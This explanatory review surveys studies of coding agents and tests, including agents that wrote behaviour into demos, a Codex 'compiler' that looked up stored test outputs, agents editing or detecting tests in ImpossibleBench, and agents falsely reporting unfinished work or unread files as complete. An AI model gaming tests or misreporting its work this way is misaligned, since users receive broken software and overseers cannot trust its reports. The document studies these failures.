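Across these runs, there were 12 cases where the library contained a complete version of a function and the demo used its own copy instead. This constructed sketch shows the difference for resizing:

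```
CONNECTED LIBRARY
library: set_width stores a column's new width
demo:    when the user drags a column edge, call the library's set_width

UNUSED LIBRARY
library: set_width stores a column's new width
demo:    when the user drags a column edge, store the new width itself
```

Both versions pass the same tests. To find out which code made the tests pass, Ma and colleagues emptied the library's function and ran them again. One of Claude's libraries had passed all 29 resize tests but now failed 12. One of GPT's still passed all 29, so its library code had not contributed to the original result. Tests also kept passing when the team emptied each of the other 11 unused functions, but some failed for each of the three connected functions it disabled for comparison.

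An unused library function has the same basic problem as an unconnected control. However, disabling a login check would show whether the check was connected only if the suite included negative tests, which confirm that unauthorized requests are rejected.

### How much the setup contributed

The tests could not detect whether the code they ran was in the library or in the demo. An agent also needed a demo to get any score, so writing the behaviour directly into it was a convenient shortcut. Ma and colleagues reply that developers normally test component libraries through a demo, and that no prompt told the agents to put the behaviour there. This is a good reason to expect better from the agents, but the problem might be less common with tests that use the library directly.

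The zeros for the runs without access are also less informative than they look. Those agents delivered no demo that the tests could use, so the researchers wrote one for each library and made it call the library's code, which made a bypass impossible. These demos also affected the scores, and correcting a mistake in one lowered a run's score from 170 to 148.

Comparing the contents of the libraries is fairer. All six libraries from the runs without access had their own code for selection, sorting and resizing, while three of the 12 from the runs with access lacked at least one of these. This supports the claim that the tests displaced some of the requested work, though on a small scale.

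The warning may have helped Claude, which bypassed the library in two of three runs without the warning and in none with it. The warning did not stop GPT from bypassing the library. The two prompts also differed in other ways, and three runs per setup are too few to measure the effect. In *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), models that received some of a task's tests performed better even when the prompt told them not to use the tests, which is another reason to doubt such warnings.

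Ma and colleagues studied one task and two agents, and they leave open how common the behaviour is.

### Two meanings of reward hacking

Reward hacking usually means raising a score by exploiting a flaw in how it is measured, for example by deleting a failing test. Ma and colleagues give three reasons for not using the term for their results. The tests were accurate, since the original table passes all 222. The agents could not read the test code, so they could not tailor their work to its details. The prompts always set the library as the goal, never the score. Ma and colleagues instead use the term "building to the test", because the agents passed accurate tests but neglected what the user had requested.

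These experiments don't settle whether the agents knew they were skipping requirements. In one run, GPT wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests a deliberate choice. But agents also described their libraries as complete when they were not, which could mean they hadn't noticed what was missing.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, use "reward hacking" more broadly. This is a different team from the one behind SusVibes. Its benchmark has 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent gets a specification and a visible test suite that mostly checks one feature at a time. A held-out suite then checks the same features in combination. The team defines the reward hacking gap as:

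```
gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed
```

In one run, an agent built a database that passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. The specification requires the combinations that the held-out tests check, and a reference solution passes both suites, so Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, whatever the agent intended.

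This definition makes the gap easy to measure, but it counts honest mistakes as hacking. The held-out tests are also harder, so an agent that had never seen the visible suite might do worse on them too, and SpecBench has no runs without visible tests for comparison. Its gap is good evidence of how far a passing suite can overstate software quality, but much weaker evidence that working towards the suite caused the shortfall.

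### Features that work alone but not together

The database shows how a large gap can arise without a deliberate exploit. Its visible tests separately covered joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. The agent wrote separate code for each operation, and each piece of code worked on its own.

A held-out test might join a table of employees to a table of departments, group the result by department and keep only some of the groups. This query failed even though every feature it needed was present. The operations had no shared record of the available columns, so the grouping code could not find the ones the join had added.

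Zhao and colleagues found this kind of failure far more often than deliberate exploits. The clearest exploit was in a task to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form the computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" then recognised each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

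Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The program managing the run chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Selecting solutions by visible tests can therefore discard better work.

Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, but none had a gap of zero. Nearly all models passed almost all the visible tests, so they differed mainly in their held-out scores.

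Larger tasks had larger gaps, especially among the worst runs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the reference solution's length. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. However, length is a poor predictor of the gap for any one task (R² = 0.21).

In a separate comparison, adding tests of combined features to the visible ones cut the database's gap from 35 points to 9, but the C compiler's gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks, the gap barely changed. Missing tests therefore explain some of these failures, but others seem to come from work the agents found difficult even with the right tests.

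### A compiler that accepts invalid programs

SpecBench's closest parallel to a missing login check comes from Claude's C Compiler, which was not built for the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000-line compiler while testing it against a well-known suite of more than 900 C programs, and the finished compiler passed the whole suite.

Zhao and colleagues then ran the compiler on their own tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones. It handled over 97% of the held-out programs that combined valid features. Almost all of the gap came from 61 tests with invalid programs, which a compiler should reject. For example, it accepted a program that passed three numbers to a function that takes two, and another that tried to leave a loop when it was not in one.

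The original suite checked that valid programs produced the right output, but not that the compiler rejected invalid ones. The open game server has the same weakness.

This is strong evidence that an agent can pass a large test suite and still omit refusals that the suite doesn't test. But the experiment didn't include a second compiler built without the suite, so the agent might have omitted the same refusals without it.

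### Hiding tests and restricting access

Hiding tests from an agent might prevent them from distorting its work. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) compared several levels of access to the tests. They altered tests to contradict the specification and told agents to follow the specification, so an agent could pass only by disobeying.

GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of these impossible tasks. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected a test and returned the expected answer. Hiding the tests unsurprisingly reduced the pass rate to nearly zero, since an agent is unlikely to produce a particular wrong answer without seeing it. It also made the agents worse at the original, possible tasks.

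Making the tests read-only restored performance on the original tasks and stopped agents from changing the tests, but agents could still write code to recognise them. On a set of simpler tasks, changing the prompt from the loosest version to one with an instruction to stop and report any flawed tests reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%.

More capable models generally cheated more in this study but had smaller gaps in SpecBench. This may be because passing an impossible test can take ingenuity, while a SpecBench gap can result from a lack of skill. Zhong and colleagues tested older models, so the cheating rates they found may not apply to current agents.

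Letting an agent see only the test results may not be enough either. Ma and colleagues hid the test code, and most of the agents that could see the results still bypassed the library. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) similarly reports that when models revised their bug fixes against a test, many of the revised fixes passed that test but failed hidden ones, even when the models had learned only whether the test passed.

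Access to tests also has benefits. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), agents build whole projects from written descriptions. Showing all the tests to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 raised its pass rate from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of projects that passed every test rose from 3 to 18. The same tests determined the score, so some of this gain may come from code fitted to them.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had agents carry out a series of requests on the same project. GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 scored 4 to 5 percentage points higher when they could see tests of existing behaviour, although the tests for each new request stayed hidden. These visible tests helped agents avoid breaking earlier features and showed them names that later work had to use. Removing tests would therefore take away useful information as well as the temptation to work only towards passing them.

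### Network programs under attack

None of these experiments attacked the finished software. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Code*, did so with small network programs that 15 models wrote inside Claude Code. There were four kinds of program:

- a DNS resolver, which looks up the network address for a website's name
- a reassembler, which rejoins data that the network has split into fragments
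- an HTTP forwarder, which passes web requests to another server
- a firewall, which decides which network traffic to allow

In the first setup, the agent had one attempt and could not run its code. In the second, it could run commands and see five to eight tests of ordinary functionality. The third added a full security specification. In every setup, the researchers then attacked the finished program with cases the agent had not seen.

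| Program | No tests: median (highest) | Tests: median (highest) | Tests and security specification: median (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS resolver | 24% (33%) | 26% (37%) | 15% (23%) |
| Reassembler | 2% (9%) | 0% (88%) | 0% (19%) |
| HTTP forwarder | 0% (25%) | 0% (42%) | 0% (25%) |
| Firewall | 0% (0%) | 0% (17%) | 0% (0%) |

The percentages are the share of attacks that succeeded, given as the median and the highest across models. The tests made little difference to the median. But the highest result rose for every kind of program, so a few models may have written less secure code when they had tests.

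Kimi-2.6's three reassemblers passed every visible test, yet 22 of the 25 attacks with a clear result (88%) succeeded. An attacker can send overlapping fragments, which cover the same part of a message and may make different machines reconstruct different data. A safe program discards any message with overlapping fragments. The agent's instructions listed this rule, but its programs sorted the fragments and joined them without checking for overlaps.

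Without tests, no more than 9% of the attacks succeeded against any model's reassemblers, so Kimi-2.6 did much worse with tests. The model could evidently write an overlap check, because its programs included one when it had the full security specification, and only two of 27 attacks succeeded against them.

When MiniMax-2.5 wrote HTTP forwarders without tests, 25% of the attacks on them succeeded, compared with 42% when it had tests. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent can introduce a weakness while repairing code to pass tests. However, every program written with tests passed them when the researchers first ran the suite, so the researchers never sent one back for repair. Any repairs must have happened while the agent was working, and the study does not show that they caused the weakness.

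The change for MiniMax-2.5 is also small. With three programs and four attacks on each, about five attacks succeeded instead of three. Kimi-2.6's increase is too large to dismiss in the same way, but it also comes from only three programs per setup. For both models, the setup with tests also let the agent run commands, so the tests may not account for the whole difference.

### Security rules that no visible test checked

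Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested followed security rules when they had the full security specification, even though the visible tests covered only ordinary function. The median model's reassemblers, forwarders and firewalls resisted every attack. This is strong evidence against the idea that agents generally do only what the tests require.

The DNS resolver was an exception. The specification required a limit on how long the resolver keeps an answer, because an attacker could otherwise plant a false address that stays in use for a long time. Seven of the 14 models that produced resolvers wrote at least one without an effective limit. The visible tests checked that stored answers expired, but not that the resolver enforced a maximum duration. Li and colleagues suggest that this gap in the tests encouraged agents to accept any duration. But every agent with the security specification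 also had the visible tests, so there is no comparison to confirm that the tests were the cause.

Another DNS protection was an implied requirement. To make replies harder to forge, a resolver can randomly mix capital and lowercase letters in the name it looks up and reject any reply that doesn't repeat the pattern. When Li and colleagues asked the models which checks a resolver needs, 13 of the 14 mentioned this one in at least one answer, but all 42 resolvers written with the original security specification lacked it. After the team added a paragraph that required it, the attack succeeded in 13 of 38 cases. Lack of knowledge can't explain most of the original omissions, and stating the requirement prevented many of them.

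Putting attacks into the visible tests can help in a similar way. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* reports an experiment with 31 tasks and models from two families. Showing the models security tests before they wrote code raised the share of programs that passed both hidden functional and hidden security tests by an average of 19.3 percentage points. It helped in seven of the nine combinations of benchmark and model and hurt in the other two.

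This result fits the idea that agents work towards the tests they can see. It also fits the simpler explanation that a security test reveals a requirement the agent might otherwise have missed. For the racing game, a visible test that tries to join a match without a token would both give the agent a target and reveal that a token is required.

The network programs are the best evidence here about security, but they are much simpler than the game. A typical one had 224 lines of Python and handled one message at a time, with no user accounts or browser code.

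## What the tests written by agents check

In most of these experiments, researchers supplied the tests that the agent could see. In ordinary work, the agent often writes both the code and the tests, runs the tests and stops when they pass. The value of a passing suite then depends on what the agent's tests check.

### A test that passes on an empty function

SWE Atlas, a benchmark by Raghavendra and colleagues, includes 90 test-writing tasks. Each task describes a behaviour of a working open-source program, and the agent writes tests for that behaviour. The tests must pass on the working program and fail after the researchers replace the relevant code with a stub that does nothing. A second model also checks that the tests cover every case on a list from experts. GPT-5.4 in Codex had the highest success rate, 44%.

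One task involved paperless-ngx, a program that archives documents and can collect them from a mailbox. The function under test applies a user's rule to the messages in the mailbox. For the stub, the researchers replaced the function's whole body with `return 0`. GPT-5.4 had tested a mailbox with two messages that the program had already seen:

```
apply the rule to a mailbox with two messages already seen
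expect the function to return 0
expect the number of recorded calls to be 0
expect the mailbox to still hold 2 messages
```

The test passes on both a correct function and an empty stub, because both leave these messages alone. The experts' tests instead used situations in which the function has to do something. In one, it has to delete messages, reducing the mailbox from three messages to one. The stub fails that test because it deletes nothing.

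GPT-5.4's test expected nothing to happen, so a function that did nothing could pass it. Conversely, the open game server passes tests that expect players to get in.

The team examined the top models' failures and found many tests with weak assertions. An assertion is a statement that compares a result with the expected one. Agents tested what a function should do but rarely what it should not do or should leave unchanged. Writing more tests didn't solve this, and better models wrote fewer but more precise tests.

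Detecting an empty function is also a weak standard for a test suite. Every model's tests met it more often than they covered the experts' list, by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. A suite can therefore show that a feature exists and still omit cases an expert would consider necessary.

### How much a passing result adds

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *SecureVibe*, compared agents' own test results with those of hidden tests. Its benchmark has 73 features from real projects, each divided into two to ten stages. At each stage, the agent receives a specification with acceptance criteria and extends its own earlier code. Hidden tests check the new behaviour, but the agent never learns the results.

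Ten agents attempted every feature. In 73.8% of the stages, the agent's last test run passed.

| Stages | Share that passed the hidden tests of new behaviour |
|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% |
| The agent's last test run passed | 52.7% |
| The agent's last test run failed | 45.2% |
| Last run passed, and the previous stage had succeeded | 71.3% |
| Last run passed, but the previous stage had failed | 24.5% |

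The agent's own result made little difference. The previous stage's outcome was far more informative, but the agent did not know that outcome. In 94.9% of cases where a stage had failed, the agent never noticed the error, so it built on faulty code and mostly tested the new addition.

These figures show only that the final test run passing adds little information about whether the work is correct. They don't show that writing tests is useless, because the study had no agents working without tests for comparison. An agent may use its tests to find and fix several errors before it finishes, and the final result doesn't reflect that benefit.

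A stage can also fail the hidden tests without missing a behaviour. In 228 of the 1,304 failed stages, the hidden tests could not compile with the agent's code, often because a required name was missing or a function had the wrong types.

When a stage ended with a failing run of the agent's own tests, the agent usually attributed the failure to an unrelated or older problem (321 of 367 stages). Running the same test on the starting code would have shown whether the problem was already there, but agents did this first in only 23 of those 321 stages. Some of their explanations may have been right, since 45.2% of the 367 stages still passed the hidden tests.

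*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* gives similar results for smaller requests. Its ten agents ran tests before 97% of 55,487 submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests for the request 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. These figures imply a failure rate of about 9% when the last run had not clearly passed. A passing run therefore barely changed the likelihood that a submission was correct, and 59% of the submissions that failed had followed one.

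### Tests that repeat a misreading

Requiring a test for every acceptance criterion is a natural response, and such coverage is associated with better results, but many stages still fail with it. In 68.4% of the FeatureArc stages, the agent's checks covered all the criteria, yet 45% of those stages failed the hidden tests. Among stages with checks for only some criteria, 58% failed.

One reason is that a test contains an expected result as well as an input, and the same agent chooses both. This constructed example shows how an agent can misread a rule and then test its own version of it:

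```
SPECIFICATION
only players in a match may receive its moves

THE AGENT'S READING
anyone who has logged in counts as a player

CODE
if the caller has a valid token, send the moves

TESTS
connect without a token: expect a refusal
connect as Bob, who is logged in but not in the match: expect the moves
```

The suite covers the criterion, includes a negative test and even has a test for Bob, the caller who exposes the fault. But that test expects the wrong result, so the whole suite passes. More tests based on the same misreading of the rule would not reveal the fault. A test based on the correct reading would expect the server to refuse Bob, and it would fail.

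Wang and colleagues examined 239 stages that failed the hidden tests even though the agent had covered every criterion, its last run had passed and the stage did not directly follow a failed one. In 54.4% of these, the agent had misread the specification or written the wrong logic. In another 24.3%, it had missed a case or built only part of the feature. Three models assigned these labels, which matched a researcher's independent labels in 92% of a sample of the failures.

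Unfair hidden tests could have produced the same pattern, so a researcher checked the first failed expectation in 60 stages. The specifications stated 34 of these expectations outright and implied 12 more, and the remaining 14 followed from the existing code. The agents therefore had the information they needed, although they sometimes had to look for it in the project.

If an agent misunderstands a specification, its tests should reject other people's correct programs. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* tested this by having four models write test suites from a specification alone. The researchers then ran the suites on the human developers' correct program and on wrong programs written for the same request.

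| Model | Suites that accepted the correct program (95% interval) | Suites that rejected wrong programs (95% interval) | Repositories with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% (47.9–63.7%) | 13.0% (1.0–28.9%) | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% (35.0–49.6%) | 83.5% (67.0–97.5%) | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% (28.7–42.5%) | 68.5% (42.5–92.7%) | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% (23.4–37.0%) | 50.8% (23.3–78.3%) | 10 |

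A test suite has to be judged on both the share of correct programs it accepts and the share of wrong programs it rejects, because a suite that rejects everything catches every wrong program. GPT-5.6's suites accepted only 30.1% of correct programs and rejected about half of the wrong ones, so their results were of very little use for telling the two apart. Fable 5's suites accepted the largest share of correct programs but also accepted most of the wrong ones.

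The rejection rates are too uncertain to rank the models. Each comes from seven to 20 repositories, because a repository counted only if the model had itself produced a wrong program there. The interval for GPT-5.6 runs from 23% to 78%. The acceptance rates are less uncertain, and even the best is only slightly above half.

Agents normally run their tests while they write the code, so they rarely leave a test failing. They may correct the test, or they may change correct code to pass a mistaken one. The experiment left out this step, so it measures how well models turn a specification into tests, not how good their finished test suites are.

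### Correct code without a test to protect it

Agents can also understand a requirement, implement it correctly and never test it. Sion and April found this when Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from precise specifications and wrote its own tests for them. One service handled documents and payments, one handled room bookings and one handled equipment loans. In all 15 runs, the finished program passed every visible and hidden test.

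The researchers then planted 46 faults, each a small change to a correct reference version, to see which ones the agent's tests would catch. Two of the faults concerned what the service remembers about a user. A payment request carries a key so that the service can recognise a retry and avoid charging twice. The specification tied this key to the user, but one fault tied it to the login session. This constructed sketch shows why an ordinary retry test would miss it:

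```
CORRECT VERSION
remember each payment by user and key

FAULTY VERSION
remember each payment by login session and key

ORDINARY TEST
Alice pays with key 7, then retries in the same session
expect one payment

MISSING TEST
Alice pays with key 7, logs in again, then retries
expect one payment
```

Both versions pass the ordinary test, but the faulty version charges Alice twice in the missing test. The other fault made the same change to the marker that records a user's place in a long list of results. Claude had tied both items to the user correctly in all five runs, but its tests never checked this and missed both faults every time.

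The danger is that another agent could later rewrite the payment code and tie the key to the session, and the original suite would still pass.

Sion and April distinguish three ways in which an agent's passing tests can mislead. The table applies them to the game server.

| Problem | How it might appear in the game | Is the code wrong now? | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting visible tests | The server recognises the test players' names and admits only them | Yes | Tests the agent has not seen |
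| Sharing a misreading | Code and tests both treat any logged-in user as a player in the match | Yes | Tests based on a correct reading of the rule |
| Leaving behaviour untested | The server refuses callers without a token, but no test tries to connect as one | Not necessarily | Removing the check and seeing whether any test fails |

The compiler Codex built from a table of stored answers is a clear case of overfitting. The FeatureArc results include many likely misreadings. Sion and April observed only untested behaviour, perhaps because their specifications were precise and the services were small.

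An open WebSocket can result from a misreading, or from an agent overlooking the same requirement in both the code and the tests.

### A verifier with a fresh start

Sion and April also tried a separate verifier, which used the same model but had not seen the builder's conversation or tests. The verifier first wrote tests from the specification without seeing the code. They froze these tests, then let the verifier read the code and add more. They also showed it up to six altered versions of the program that its tests had failed to catch.

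The verifier caught 95.4% of the planted faults, and the builder's own tests caught 85.1%. Most faults were easy for both to catch, and their results differed on only 12 of the 46. The verifier did better on 11 of those 12, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006 after correction). It caught the two faults involving the session in six of ten cases.

Most of the faults the verifier caught were found by tests it wrote from the specification before seeing the code. The verifier also raised questions that the specification had left open. A verifier based on GPT-5.5, a model from another company, caught 85.1% of the faults, no more than the builder did. This is weak evidence against mixing models in general, since the study tried only one pair.

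The verifier also made mistakes. Using its tests as an automatic gate would have blocked a correct program in 14 of the 15 runs. A defect in the researchers' test runner caused six of these errors, but with the defect fixed, the gate would still have blocked eight. Under 1% of individual tests were wrong, but one wrong test was enough to block a program.

Using a fresh session helped much less in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. Ten models each reviewed pairs of programs written for the same request, one correct and one wrong. The reviewers worked in fresh sessions and could write and run tests. In only 2% to 13% of pairs did the correct program pass their tests and the wrong one fail, with Opus 5.5 doing best.

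The kind of fault may explain much of the difference. Sion and April introduced faults by making small changes to correct programs. The wrong programs in the review experiment contained mistakes that agents had made and usually submitted after running tests. Those mistakes are harder to catch and closer to what a reviewer of an agent's work would face. The verifier's success is therefore promising for small services with clear rules, but it doesn't establish that a second agent will catch a missing check in a larger project.

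### Comparison with people's tests

None of these four studies compares agents with people writing tests under the same conditions, so the results show weaknesses in agents' tests but don't show that people's tests are better. SWE Atlas uses experts' solutions as a reference, but the experts also set the tasks and their solutions had to pass, so those solutions don't show how an ordinary developer would score.

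In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) compared agent-written tests with human-written ones. They removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust, then had three agents write new ones. They measured how many mutants (small deliberate faults) each suite caught. They also replaced the functions with stubs, much as SWE Atlas does, and counted the tests that still passed.

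| Author of the tests | Mutants caught | Tests that passed on stubs | Tests per project, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 81.8% | 13.5% | 299 |
| Cursor, Grok 4.6 | 77.6% | 12.3% | 162 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.4% | 8.1% | 47 |
| People | 62.5% | 10.7% | 263 |

Tests written by all three agents caught more mutants than tests written by people. Tests that pass on an empty function, like the one for paperless-ngx, were about as common in people's suites as in agents', so this weakness isn't specific to agents.

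Pasternak and colleagues attribute much of the agents' lead to the number of tests the agents wrote. That is plausible for Claude Code, which averaged 219 tests per C++ project, while people averaged 49. It doesn't explain Codex's lead, because Codex wrote fewer tests than people in all three languages. The lead also shrank as projects grew, and on the largest ones Codex did about as well as people.

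The comparison may also favour the agents because their only task was to write a thorough suite for finished code, with no limit on how much text they could process. The human-written suites were whatever tests each project had accumulated.

*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) also reports results in favor of the agents' tests. It compares Claude's tests with two collections of human-written tests using four methods, including mutation testing and undoing past changes to the code. Claude's tests were broadly comparable on all four.

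*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) examined test files from GitHub pull requests without running them. It classed an assertion as strong if it checked something specific, such as an exact value, and weak if it checked only that a result existed. Of the agents' assertions, 85.4% were strong, compared with 88.1% of people's. Agents' files also contained about twice as many kinds of boundary input, such as zero or an empty list, as people's.

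However, the analysis could not read the plain `assert` statements used with pytest, a popular Python testing tool. It found assertions in only 7% of files written by people and 16% of files written by agents, in samples of equal size. Jhanglani and colleagues acknowledge that this invalidates a direct comparison, so the small difference in strength is weak evidence either way.

These comparisons are evidence that agents' tests aren't generally weak, but they don't show how often agents and people test for unauthorized callers. A strong assertion that the rightful player sees the right score doesn't check whether the code refuses a stranger, and neither does a test with an empty list. As described earlier, mutation scores don't reveal a missing check, because a tool can't delete a check that the code lacks.

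Pasternak and colleagues studied 675 records of Codex writing tests for existing code. In 75 (11.1%), the agent kept a faulty expected result. In some of these, it had recognised that the program's behaviour was wrong but wrote a test that preserved it. In 103 (15.3%), it left relevant code unread or knowingly skipped something it should have tested.

An agent that tests the open game server this way could record "a caller without a token can join" as the expected result. The suite would then fail when somebody added the missing login check, as one test did in Meiklejohn's social app.

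## What agents report about unfinished work

A missing check does less harm if the agent mentions it in its closing message. A user who reads that the WebSocket does not yet check tokens can delay the launch or ask for the check. If the agent reports only that login is finished, a user who doesn't read the code, or another agent that later continues the work from that message, has little reason to look further.

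An agent's report on its work is unfaithful if it makes a claim that the agent's own records contradict or don't support. But a report can be accurate and still leave the user unaware of a gap. For example, "Added login checks to the six ordinary routes, and all tests pass" may be true, but it doesn't tell the user that the WebSocket still lacks a login check. A study that looks only for false claims won't count this omission.

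### Two samples of agents' claims

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents' reports on their work with records of the sessions that produced them. The team drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions from developers who agreed to have their work with coding agents logged. They took at most one report from each session and kept 435. One researcher checked the claims against the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established, but not simply because there was no test.

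Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more. Some of these claims were minor, such as a wrong count in an otherwise usable comparison, so 37% is not the share of reports that conceal missing work. The true share of unfaithful reports could be higher, because the team did not count claims it could not confirm or refute from the surviving records.

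To find out what kinds of unfaithful claims agents make, Yang and colleagues used a separate sample of 339 claims. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the work, in three ways:

| How the claim overstated success | Claims | Share of the 339 |
|---|---|---|
| It described the work as complete when a required part was missing | 110 | 32.4% |
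| It promised behaviour under a condition that the code did not handle | 71 | 20.9% |
| It treated a smaller result, such as a passing build, as proof that a feature worked | 56 | 16.5% |

The rows add up to slightly more than 235 because some claims fit more than one.

The 69.3% figure can't be applied to the 435 reports. A claim entered the second sample only if a user noticed a problem and objected, and users probably notice a broken feature more often than a mistaken technical explanation.

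### "All tasks complete"

One claim in the second sample concerned a database. The task required newly created, rebuilt and recovered tables to have the same indexes, which are structures that speed up searches. The agent wrote the code, two tests that compared indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." This constructed sketch simplifies what the code did:

```
update a table:
    if the table already has the new kind of key, stop
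    change the key
    create the indexes
```

If a table already had the new kind of key but lacked its indexes, the code would exit early and never create them. The requirement was stated, the code to create the indexes existed, and the tests passed. A later reading of the source code revealed the early exit.

In another session, a user asked the agent to replace a text field for domains with a dropdown list. The agent changed one form and the server code, the build passed, and the agent reported that all changes were in place. But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes. As with the login check in the racing games, the agent made the change in one place and missed another that needed it.

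After a user objected, fixing the problem took a median of three more messages from the user and under six minutes of recorded agent time. These figures cover only problems that someone caught.

### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the session's records. It picks out the claims that can be checked, looks for evidence in the records, labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, and gives reasons. It has no access to anything that happened after the report. For comparison, the team gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it found any unfaithful claims.

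The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports. FaithDetector found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. The simple question found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of its alarms were correct.

The overall score, macro-F1, combines these rates. F1 is a balance between the share of alarms that are correct (precision) and the share of cases found (recall):

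```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
macro-F1 = average of F1 for unfaithful claims and F1 for faithful claims
```

FaithDetector's F1 was 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful ones, for a macro-F1 of 93.06%. The simple question scored 80.42%. The improvement is clear, but the correct answers were the team's own labels, and the detector may share some of the team's mistakes.

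In one case, an agent reported that a list had infinite scroll, but the code loaded more entries only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector caught the mismatch, but the simple question did not. FaithDetector would also have a claim to check if an agent wrote that every connection required a login, but not if the report never mentioned the WebSocket.

### What developers objected to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories. They defined misalignment as a breakdown that became visible when a developer corrected the agent or objected. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 possible episodes from the logs, and a second pass removed those that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two researchers checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

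Agents reported their own work inaccurately in 22.58% of the episodes. Typically, the agent claimed that something was finished or working, and the developer's next message showed that it wasn't. In 27.56% of these cases, or roughly 1,000 episodes, the agent had also violated an explicit constraint. For example, it might report a condition as satisfied although the required file was missing. These episodes come closest to an agent skipping a stated requirement and then reporting it as done.

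The 22.58% is a share of visible breakdowns, so it doesn't measure how many sessions or reports were inaccurate. It also excludes any false claim that the developer believed or silently corrected. For example, a developer who never tried to connect without a token would have had no reason to dispute a claim that login was complete.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of breakdowns per user message fell, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. False reports did not necessarily become more common, because the total was shrinking. The rise in share was not statistically significant when code editors and command-line tools were analyzed separately. Inaccurate self-reporting accounted for 26.66% of episodes in command-line sessions and 20.36% in editors, and the command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months, so the changing mix of tools may explain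 part of the trend.

Yang and colleagues took the claims they included from the self-reporting problems that Tang and colleagues had identified. The two studies therefore don't independently confirm that overstated success is the usual self-reporting problem.

### Completion claims on set tasks

Researchers can use set tasks to examine reports that no user has challenged. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents had to create, extend or improve other agents. The team compared final reports with the session, the delivered code and the feedback the agent had received. These records contradicted claims of completion in six of 42 reports on newly created agents and three of 19 reports on improved agents. They did not contradict any of the reports that admitted partial failure.

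Most of the reports passed this check, but most of the software was poor. The newly created agents scored an average of 11.2 out of 100 on cases the builder had not seen. Eleven of them averaged 9.9 on these hidden cases after scoring at least 90 on the visible ones, so a builder could honestly report success and be wrong.

The extended agents often had gaps like the unconnected controls described earlier. In 28 of 33 deliveries, some requested capabilities were absent, never called or only partly implemented. When the team ran the 33 delivered agents, 13 reported outcomes that their logs or saved data contradicted. One left four of its five required types of output empty in every hidden case but still reported the run as complete.

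Advani (2026) examined only failed tasks in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, agents that gave an explicit completion signal falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. The rate was higher on easier tasks because agents claimed completion after very little exploration, so false claims are not limited to work that is too hard for the agent.

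### Claims to have reviewed every file

OverclaimBench tests agents on a task that they can do but that may be long. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of 100 to 519 files, write a short brief, and describe how they had scoped the review. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output.

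Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). The table shows what they reported, as a percentage of all runs:

| Model | Read every file | Disclosed the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
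| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All 12 models | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% |

In 52.8% of the 774 incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both misleading, 80.4% in total. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim but usually didn't mention the gap, so counting only false statements would make its reports look much better than they were.

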